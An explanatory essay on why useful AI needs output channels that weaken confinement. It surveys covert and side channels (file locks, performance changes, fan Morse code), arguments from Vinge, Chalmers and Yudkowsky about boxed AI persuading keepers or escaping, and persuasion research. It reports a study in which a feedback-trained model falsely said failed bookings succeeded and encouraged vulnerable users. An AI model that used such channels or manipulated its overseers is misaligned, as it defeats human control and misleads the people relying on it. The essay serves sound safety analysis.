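# Why useful advanced AI needs channels to the world that weaken confinement

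## Confinement, output channels and kinds of AI system

Confinement, also called boxing or containment, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside only through channels its operators have chosen. Suppose a very capable system runs in a locked room, on a computer with a keyboard and a screen but no network card, loudspeaker or printer. As long as nobody reads the screen, the system is about as harmless as software can be, but it is also useless. Then a chemist asks it which of forty candidate compounds the laboratory should make first. The system names one, and the chemist orders the reagents and gives two colleagues a month's work. The system's answer has now changed what happens outside the machine, which is why the laboratory bought it.

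Confinement appeals to people who worry about advanced AI because it seems to offer useful answers without the dangers of a system that can act freely in the world. The objection is that any channel that carries useful output also lets the system influence the world, and that customers keep paying for wider channels. Assessing this objection requires fairly exact vocabulary, much of which comes from computer security and is half a century old.

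### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which was not written with AI in mind, describes a customer who gives private data to a program owned by someone else, the "service". A program that calculates a person's taxes is one example. The service needs the data to do its job, and the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson saw two ways the service could harm the customer. It may do its job badly, which leaves the wrong results as evidence, or it may leak the data, which usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it can transmit information only to its caller. On this account, confinement is a condition that people impose on a program while it runs, so the same program can be confined in one run and unconfined in another.

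Much of the note lists ways a service can leak data. The service can write the data to a file in its owner's directory or send a message to the owner's program. One of the less obvious leaks is through the bill, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

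A service that can read certain files but not write to them can also leak information, if the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The service holds a file open to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and an accomplice outside detects the signal by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files for timing, the service can send a stream of bits. It can also send a message by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another program on the shared machine can detect from changes in the machine's performance. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding gets the message through as long as the service has any effect on performance.

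Lampson sorted these routes into storage that an outsider can later read, "legitimate" channels such as the bill, and "covert" channels, which were not intended to transfer information. For AI, the useful distinction is between a route meant to carry information and a *side channel*, which carries information although nobody meant it to. The time an answer takes is a common example. Shmatikov's lecture slides on Lampson's note, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe timing channels as transmitting by when something happens rather than by what happens. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy writes that an AI system that controls its own processor's cooling fan could use it to send hidden signals in Morse code.

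An *output channel* is any route, intended or not, by which a system's actions can change something outside it. Examples include text on a screen, files, network requests and, if someone is listening, the sound of the computer's fan.

Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. This would work, but he called it "quite impractical" because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system, since those can leak information. He preferred a rule he called masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Enforcement can take a lot of machine time, so a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much information the covert channels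 can carry.

### Bandwidth

Such a ceiling limits *bandwidth*, the amount of information a channel carries, measured in bits. One bit distinguishes two messages, such as yes and no, and n bits distinguish at most 2 to the power n. The chemist's question has forty possible answers, so the answer needs six bits, since five would cover only 32. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs exactly ten bits.

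Ordinary prose can carry far more information. If a system writes 300 words and draws each from a vocabulary of only 1,024, each word can carry up to ten bits and the whole answer up to 3,000. The number of possible answers has more than 900 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones for anyone to check in advance.

A limit on bandwidth has to state whether it applies to each answer, each second or the life of the system, because a side channel that leaks only one bit a second passes 86,400 bits in a day. A count of bits also measures how many messages a system can choose among, not how much the choice matters. A yes-or-no answer to "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" is one bit, but a wrong answer could cause an accident.

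### Oracles, tools and agents

A system's channels depend on how people have set up the computer it runs on. The terms oracle, tool AI and agent describe what a system is allowed to do without a person's approval.

An *oracle* is a system meant only to answer questions. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. He analysed the idea with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

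A *tool AI* supplies information or plans and leaves every action to people. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who in 2012 criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation working on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. In his account, both tools and agents first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data at hand. A tool then displays the result in a form that a person can use, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one.

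An *agent* pursues a task by taking actions itself, often many in a row without someone approving each one. Definitions vary widely beyond that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses working tests for the products it surveys rather than adopting one of these definitions. To qualify, a system must make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer, choose which tools to use, cope with vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

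Planning a trip shows how an oracle, a tool and an agent differ. Someone in Leeds has to attend a three-day conference in Lisbon. She can ask an oracle for the cheapest flight that lands before six on Monday evening, and it may only reply with a flight number. A tool takes her dates and budget and returns an itinerary with ranked flights, the reasons for the ranking, two hotels within walking distance and perhaps a completed booking form, but she makes every payment herself. She can give an agent a card number and tell it to get her there and back for under £600. It searches for flights, chooses one, logs in, pays, writes to the hotel about her late arrival and puts the times in her calendar. If the airline cancels the flight, the agent may rebook without asking her.

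The oracle and the tool are similar here, since neither books anything without the user, and they differ mainly in how much work they leave her to do. There are several kinds of agent. As Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* separates a "genie", which carries out one high-level command and waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which autonomously pursues objectives that may be long-range. Both are agents in the sense above. Some systems are mixed, such as a booking system that acts as an agent until checkout, where it becomes a tool because it must stop for the user's approval.

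A tool that has no permission to act on the world can also need a channel to it. A travel tool needs current fares, so it queries the airlines' servers, and each query is a network request to a machine that someone else runs. Karnofsky addressed this by describing a tool that takes its data as fixed, or at most gathers more through a short list of simple actions that people have judged safe beforehand. In the locked room, that tool would have to work from a timetable that someone brought in on a disk.

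Karnofsky also meant that a "tool" has no aims of its own. He contrasted it with the oracles he had read about, which he took to be goal-driven systems confined to a box. People disagree about whether a very capable system can work without aims. Permissions cannot settle the question, because two systems may both be allowed only to give answers on a single screen and still differ completely in what shapes those answers.

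Few of the leading AI systems of late 2026 are close to fully confined. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. All of them could write to a computer, and 20 supported a common standard for connecting outside tools. By August 2026, the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents as ordinary examples of what an agent does "with little to no human oversight".

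### Misaligned systems

A system is *misaligned* when its aims differ from those its operators intended. A system's "aims" are the results it chooses its outputs to bring about, and the word does not imply feelings or malice. Suppose a developer wants the Lisbon planner to suggest good trips, but trains it on whether customers accept its suggestions. Training may produce a system that is good at getting suggestions accepted, which it could do by falsely stating that only one seat remains, even though nobody programmed it to be dishonest.

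If a system has the aims its makers intended, a wider channel mostly makes it more useful. Some dangers remain, because the system can be mistaken and because, as *Superintelligence 15* notes, people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as planned. But the system itself is not trying to use the channel to cause harm. If the system is misaligned, safety depends on confinement, and therefore on how much the channel lets through. According to LessWrong, a goal-driven oracle could have a deep effect on the world even through limited channels, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. If that compatibility could be guaranteed, there would be little need for confinement.

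In practice operators seldom know which sort of system they have. Testing is of limited help, because models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as tests and to behave differently on them than in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects several published accounts of how loss of control might happen. In one, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trace an irreversible loss of control to misalignment combined with self-preservation, which they expect to emerge because staying in operation is useful for almost any aim. They say that skill at deception, programming and long-term planning would make a misaligned system more dangerous. Ajeya Cotra claims that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably ends in loss of control unless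 developers take specific countermeasures, because present training methods inadvertently produce misalignment.

These arguments are about where AI development leads, and Cotra's in particular is open to challenge. The case for caring about channels requires only a serious chance of misalignment, and an operator who saw no such chance would have little reason to confine the system.

### The walls and the permitted door

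Whether a confined system can leak is a separate question from what its permitted output channel lets through. The first question covers everything that should carry no information out, including the missing network card, the software that keeps programs apart and the fan. Lampson's note is mostly about such leaks. Yampolskiy thinks long-term, secure confinement of AI is unlikely, and offers his own protocol as a way to gain a little time. There is some ground for his pessimism, since Lampson did not expect there to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Still, engineers can look for leaks and repair them one by one, and the chemist loses no answers when somebody takes the fan out of the system's control.

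Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that even an AI system in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. They think a sufficiently knowledgeable and skilful oracle could trick or persuade the people in charge into giving it more control. Lampson's definition of confinement does not cover this risk, because it makes an exception for the caller. His customer wants the whole answer and fears only a third party, but with a misaligned AI system, the person reading the answer is the most exposed.

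The argument that useful AI needs channels which weaken confinement concerns the channels the system is permitted to use. It can therefore assume that all other channels are blocked, since better shielding will not remove any difficulty that remains under that assumption. Permitted channels can still contain side channels. For example, the chemist can learn something from an answer's delay that is not in its words. Lampson's masking rule addresses this by having the operator fix the time at which every answer appears, so that quick and slow calculations look the same from outside. Masking the words in the same way would require the chemist to decide what the answer says, which she cannot do because she is asking for information she does not have.

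## The argument that a useful system cannot be fully confined

The chemist cannot fix an answer in advance if she needs to learn something new from it. Writers on AI have based a general argument on this difficulty since at least 1993.

### Vinge, Chalmers and the 2012 oracle paper

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confining superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who expected such machines in the near future and saw them as a threat, but thought people could hold them behind rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, within some years of their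 own time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, the prisoner can think for a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge guessed that such a machine would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think. The prisoner's only advantage is speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity" to distinguish it from a mind that is also deeper than a human one. The masters follow the prisoner's advice because it helps them, so caution alone may not protect them.

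The story rests on intuition, and Vinge does not say what the advice would be. The prisoner also has a lot of time to think but little new information to think about. If its masters take one minute to reply to a message, the wait is almost two years for the prisoner, so it learns about them very slowly. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind instead of using physical barriers. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

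In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) partly supports a safety measure in which developers create early AI systems inside a simulated world and study their behaviour before giving them access to the real one. In the ideal version, which he calls a leakproof singularity, nothing can get out of the simulation. Chalmers concludes that this is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting to them. At a minimum, they must observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation.

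This applies even to a system that never addresses anyone, but it shows only that there is some leak. Chalmers's argument that a leak can lead to an escape relies on what the system knows about people. Its keepers presumably have some way to release it, and it can tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if they did. He thinks persuasion would be straightforward for a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. It could study human psychology and work out which messages lead to release.

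Keepers who want to prevent this must also stop information from getting in. Chalmers says they should not talk to the system or tell it about themselves, and should minimise quirks in the simulation that hint at a designer. This makes the system less useful, since a system with no information about human bodies cannot design a drug for them. Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for the first systems at or somewhat above human level, because he thinks people could reasonably expect to observe those for a while without losing control. He considers the method hopeless only for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

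Two years later, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reached a mixed verdict in *Thinking inside the box*, their paper on oracles. They found their survey of control methods generally discouraging. They wanted physical barriers in every case but judged them insufficient, and they considered the other methods variously insufficient, problematic or dangerous. They warned in particular against naive reliance on a virtual world. But they also saw reasons to think an oracle safer than a general AI. They argued that keeping an oracle accurate and contained is a strictly simpler problem than making a general AI safe, and that a box makes many ways of controlling a system's motives more effective. They thought work on motives was promising and the field so young that a few good ideas might bring rapid progress.

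### Alice

Vinge and Chalmers both describe a system that escapes, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) give a version of the argument in which the system does not need to. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they recall how they used to answer proposals for boxing about fifteen years earlier. They would point out that anyone could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. That AI would be safe, but it would not cure cancer or do anything else.

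Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and its owners hope to obtain miraculous new technology through her. She will almost inevitably do many things she does not fully understand, because she is helping to build what no human could build alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Alice in effect becomes the AI's arms and legs.

Even if Alice is honest, suspicious and impossible to bribe, a confined AI could still affect the world through her. Suppose it gives her a two-hundred-step recipe for a cheap solar panel. She can follow each step, such as holding a mixture at 340 degrees for six hours, and she can test whether the finished panel produces as much electricity as promised. But she does not know why step 112 calls for a trace of a particular metal, or what a million of these panels will do after ten years on people's roofs. If the AI has aims of its own, the metal may be there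 to serve them, and Alice would add it without the AI ever leaving its box.

Yudkowsky and Soares say people often mistake this argument for a claim about manipulation. They do think a sufficiently clever AI could probably persuade even a very wary gatekeeper. In a footnote, Yudkowsky recalls playing the AI in a private chat and winning a $20 bet by persuading the other player to let him out. One person's success against one other person is thin evidence about what a machine could do, but the example of Alice does not depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that humanity might one day build AI systems that want good outcomes, but they reject the hope of getting good outcomes from an unaligned AI by keeping it in a box.

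### The four premises

Set out step by step, the argument has four premises.

1. A system is worth building only if its output changes something outside.
2. The change passes through a channel.
3. The system selects what passes, and its operators cannot foresee all the effects, because they use the system for what they could not work out themselves.
4. If the system's aims differ from those of its operators, the channel serves the system's aims too.

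Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Even someone who runs a system purely to study it reads the results and does something different because of them, if only writing a paper. Premise 2 follows from the definition of an output channel. The channel includes Alice's hands as well as the cables that leave the computer.

Yudkowsky defends premise 3's claim about foresight at length in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human or greater ability. People want to use such a system where it is cleverer than they are, so it will consider options that they would miss. The final effects of its outputs also depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. In his example, people in the thirteenth century could look at a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air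 comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that they did not know. He argues that if people can trace every effect of an AI's plan before carrying it out, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain.

This conflates not knowing the answer to a question with not knowing what will happen if one acts on the answer. Alice knows neither. The chemist does not know which of her forty compounds is the most promising, but she drew up the list and may know that none of them is explosive. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for an open-ended invention than for a choice among familiar options.

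Premise 4 assumes that a single output can serve both the operators' purposes and the system's. Operators might hope to avoid this by building a system that has only the skill they want. *AGI Ruin* compares that to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, another page of the book's supplement, and add that "just talking" is not a narrow task, because a system has to understand a great deal about the world to converse well. The comparison is fair for tasks as similar as driving red and blue cars, but how far a skill spreads depends on the task. The same page contrasts chatbots with chess engines, which did not need to be general.

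### From a trade-off to an impossibility

The premises support the weak conclusion that usefulness and confinement trade off. Let S be the set of outputs that the operators allow, V(S) the value to them of the best output in S, and H(S) the harm that the worst output in S could do. If the operators widen the channel to allow a larger set T that contains everything in S, then V(T) is at least as large as V(S), and H(T) is at least as large as H(S), because every output in S is still available. If S contains only one fixed message, which appears whatever the question, V(S) and H(S) are both close to zero, as they are for the computer in the concrete. Even a misaligned system can only give outputs that are in S, though it may not give the best one.

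A channel can carry longer messages and still be narrower in this sense. For example, operators might require each answer to come with a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer is right. The messages become longer, but the operators reject many answers they would have accepted before. The notation also does not specify how fast V and H grow, so a slightly larger set might add a great deal of value and hardly any harm.

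The strong conclusion is that no setting is both useful enough and safe enough. In the same notation, every S has either a V(S) below what the operators need or an H(S) above what they can tolerate. Neither limit appears in the four premises. The figures in this table are invented, but they show why the limits matter.

| What the system may do | Value per year | Chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|
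| Choose from a fixed list | £1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Write reports | £50 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Act freely online | £2 billion | 1 in 10 |

Each step down the table brings more value and more danger, as the weak conclusion predicts. A company that needs £1 million a year and can tolerate a risk of 1 in 100,000 should choose the fixed list. If the same company needed £1 billion a year, no setting would be acceptable, even though its system, channels and risk tolerance were unchanged. The strong conclusion therefore requires a fifth premise about how much usefulness is enough.

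### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky sets a very high standard for usefulness. Item 5 of *AGI Ruin* describes a "safe-but-useless" trade-off, though it concerns weak systems rather than channels. He writes that a very weak AI is safe, and so is a sponge, but neither will prevent a rival from building an AI that destroys the world six months later. A confined system that cured cancer would be useful in the ordinary sense, but it would fail Yudkowsky's test unless it also stopped the rival.

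He sets the test there because he does not think one developer's caution can last. The chips that run AI, called GPUs, are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that someone must use AI to carry out a *pivotal act*, one large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

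In item 7, Yudkowsky adds that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. People cannot perform one unaided, because their opponents are about as strong as they are. They would have to rely on a system that can work out what they cannot, and he thinks they could not check its plan. He also holds that boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs. Together these claims lead to the strong conclusion, because any system a box can hold is too weak to perform a pivotal act.

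Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so his conclusion does not depend on demanding perfect safety. It depends mostly on the requirement that the system be useful, and the evidence for part of that requirement is limited. He notes that nobody in his community has named a weak pivotal act, and he sees no reason why one should exist. But he also says that all the known pivotal acts are too far outside respectable politics to propose. Anyone with a promising idea might therefore have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public suggestions is only weak evidence that none exists.

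In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. But he thinks that aligned AI could greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them decisive. It could advance alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up the "free energy" in the world, meaning opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

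Christiano also objects that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to regard it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary influence on policy has a better chance, although he admits success on this scale would be historically unusual.

Christiano's account lowers the amount that any one output has to achieve, but it does not by itself show that a useful system can be confined. His examples concern aligned systems, and the people confining a system may not know whether it is aligned. They cannot simply trust its research, although catching it trying to deceive them would give them a convincing demonstration of the risk. The risks of many small contributions also add up, so splitting up the work helps only if the smaller outputs are much safer. If the world needs a thousand contributions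 and each carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. If the chance for each is 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1 per cent.

The dispute remains open, partly because neither man argues his side in full. Yudkowsky does not show how he reached his figure of two years, and Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

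### Clever enough to help, too weak to deceive

Much also depends on the order in which AI systems acquire their abilities. A system might be clever enough to help with important research but not to deceive the people confining it. Christiano expects AI to generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. If its abilities had the same profile as a human's, he would expect it to become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, though either could come first.

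He leans towards research. Developers who want research will train systems mainly for it, give them suitable tools and have many of them work together, whereas a system that manipulates people often works alone. He also very weakly suspects that humans are easier to beat at research because it is so unlike anything they evolved to do.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to make the world radically safer but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Confinement can be one of those countermeasures. A box that would not hold a superintelligence might hold a weaker system, which would extend the period in which people can use AI safely. Carlsmith doubts that people can count on such a period, especially a long one.

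*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines 10,000 software emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, all running at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year without any of them being cleverer than a human. But Vinge thought that speed alone would be enough to free his prisoner. The emulations are reassuring because they are trustworthy, and the essay acknowledges that developers would have to align AI systems of about human ability before relying on them in this way.

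The skills needed to help and to deceive may also overlap more in alignment research than in other fields. A system that designs a secure AI has to understand how attackers break into software and how an agent might mislead its overseers. The overlap is probably smaller for a system that does chemistry. Even in alignment research, being good at the work may not mean being good at deception, at least among people, since an excellent security engineer can be very bad at lying.

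Keepers would also need to notice when the safe period ends. Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that hide how capable it is. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training selects strongly against any system that holds back. He adds that before any system can design advanced nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This reply is good for abilities that developers measure and reward, but weaker for abilities they don't want to train, such as misleading the keepers.

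### Which premise each escape attacks

Restricting an oracle's output to a few bits challenges premise 3, the claim that operators cannot foresee the effects of what they let through. If operators write the list of possible answers themselves, they can consider the consequences of each one before they ask the question.

Machine-checked proofs also challenge premise 3, but they do so by reducing the need for foresight. The operators write a specification, an exact formal statement of what the output must satisfy. A proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, rejects any output whose proof fails. The system's motives for choosing an output do not affect whether that output meets the specification. People who prefer to inspect outputs themselves reply to premise 3 that judging an answer is usually easier than finding one. Christiano believes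 this about research in general, but Yudkowsky denies it for any output powerful enough to be pivotal.

One objection to premise 4, the claim that the channel also serves the system's aims, is that a system can be designed to have no reason to influence its readers. A counterfactual oracle, for example, is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its aims may still differ from its operators', but if the design works, nothing a reader does can advance them. Another objection to premise 4 is that a system may be too weak to deceive its keepers. Such a system might want to use the channel for its own ends, but it could not find an output that did so without the keepers noticing.

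In arguing against the pivotal act, Christiano disputes only the fifth premise, about how useful the AI must be. If the requirement is lower, narrower channels can be enough to meet it. Six bits that pick out one compound from forty could save the chemist a year of work, though they will not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

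## How answers alone change the world

A system that can only produce text still changes the world if someone acts on what it writes. A reader may believe an answer and behave differently. If the answer is a program or a design, people may run it or build it without fully understanding it. Developers may also use a system's answers to train another system. The restrictions on the original system do not apply to the reader, the program or the new system, any of which may have an internet connection even if the original has none.

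### Changing what readers believe and do

Text can change what people do even when there is no skill or intention behind it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade. A forecast can even cause what it predicts, as when a published warning of a bank run leads customers to withdraw their money.

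A misaligned system that wanted a particular result would need something more dependable than an accident, and it might try persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several large trials of AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 language models that argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. One of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

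*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which those trials did not do. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants discussed one of ten policy positions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a neutral chat.

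| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. Narrowing a text channel therefore weakens persuasion, but not in proportion, since the AI lost about four-fifths of its words and less than a third of its effect.

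False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. This matters for confinement because operators might hope that readers would notice when a system starts to mislead them.

An opinion affects the world only if the person acts on it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. All the conversations were typed, so the experiment doesn't show how the canvassers would have done face to face.

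*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 14,779 British adults, in which AI systems tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in the other. But the models and strategies that shifted opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from those who already did. If the same holds for the keepers of a confined system, the system may get more access more easily from someone who already half wants to grant it than from a firm opponent, and opinion surveys would be a poor guide to what either would do.

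Most of the effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. But a keeper might talk to a system every day, and these trials did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

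### Wary experts

These results fall far short of showing that an AI could control a wary expert. The participants were paid volunteers with only an opinion, a signature or a pound at stake. An engineer deciding whether to give a system network access knows the subject, has colleagues to consult and could lose a great deal by agreeing. Political questions also tend to have reasonable arguments on both sides, which makes it easier to change one's mind. But AI can also shift people's beliefs about matters of fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI, compared with 9 after they talked to other people.

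*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, not yet peer reviewed) offers some evidence that wariness limits AI persuasion. Before a conversation with an AI, some of the 3,208 American participants saw a short warning that AI systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in belief by about half. Telling participants which position the AI would argue for made no significant further difference.

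A one-paragraph warning halved the effect, which is encouraging, but participants who read it still moved by about four points on average. A trained keeper might resist more. However, if a system had many keepers and only one had to give in, it would not need to persuade the average keeper. The informal AI-box role-plays, such as the game in which Yudkowsky won $20, tested wary gatekeepers but were not controlled experiments.

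In all of these persuasion trials, the experimenters told the AI what to argue for. The results indicate how well current systems can persuade people when instructed to, but give no evidence that any system has tried to use its readers to carry out a plan of its own.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A system can also learn to manipulate people without being told to. The Lisbon travel planner that learns to lie about the last remaining seat was invented, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained something very similar in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small language model that already had safety training and let it chat with users simulated by other language models. These users gave each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of the kinds of reply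 that users liked, and repeated the process several times.

In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

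In another setting, the model advised people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. Some users liked replies that encouraged the behaviour, and the rest preferred honest advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify and encourage them while treating everyone else properly. An operator who sampled a hundred conversations would expect to find about two bad ones.

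Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals, and sometimes better.

The experiment made manipulation easier to learn than it might be in practice. The simulated users were designed to reward it, and the text describing the vulnerable users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model did not need a long-term plan to manipulate users, because training favoured replies that got better ratings. This is troubling for confinement because operators can create a system that manipulates its readers just by training it on what those readers say they like.

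Later work with real people supports part of this picture. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Across the trials, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, even though the most persuasive prompt told them to provide facts and evidence. The models had instructions to persuade, so this is a weaker result than manipulation that arises from ratings alone.

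When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less, many users demanded it back. The model had not been trying to recruit supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe the case, ask what a clever system could do if it tried. The case doesn't settle that question, but it does show that a system's style of writing can put pressure on the company that decides whether to keep running it.

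### Programs and designs

Suppose a water company asks a confined AI system for a program that schedules its pumps to use less electricity. The system writes 3,000 lines of code. Engineers test the program against last year's demand, find that it saves 8 per cent and install it. The program then adjusts the pumps every five minutes, more than 100,000 times a year. It must be connected to the pumps to do its job, so code written by the AI system controls them even though the system itself never had a connection.

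Like Alice's solar panel, the program may work as promised and still do harm. It could contain a rule, added by mistake or planted by a misaligned system, that empties a reservoir under conditions that did not occur last year. Warnings about persuasion would do little to help the engineers, since the program passed their tests. They could read the code, but a well-hidden fault can be very hard to find.

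The engineers could also confine the program by letting it choose only among pump settings that keep every reservoir above a safe level, and having a separate device enforce the limit. That would remove the danger to the reservoirs but give up some of the savings. It works because the engineers know what a safe water level is. Such limits would be much harder to draw up for a new drug or a new kind of microbe.

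Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants in Alice's position with access to a biology laboratory. No such system exists, and they cite no experiment to support the claim.

### Answers as training data

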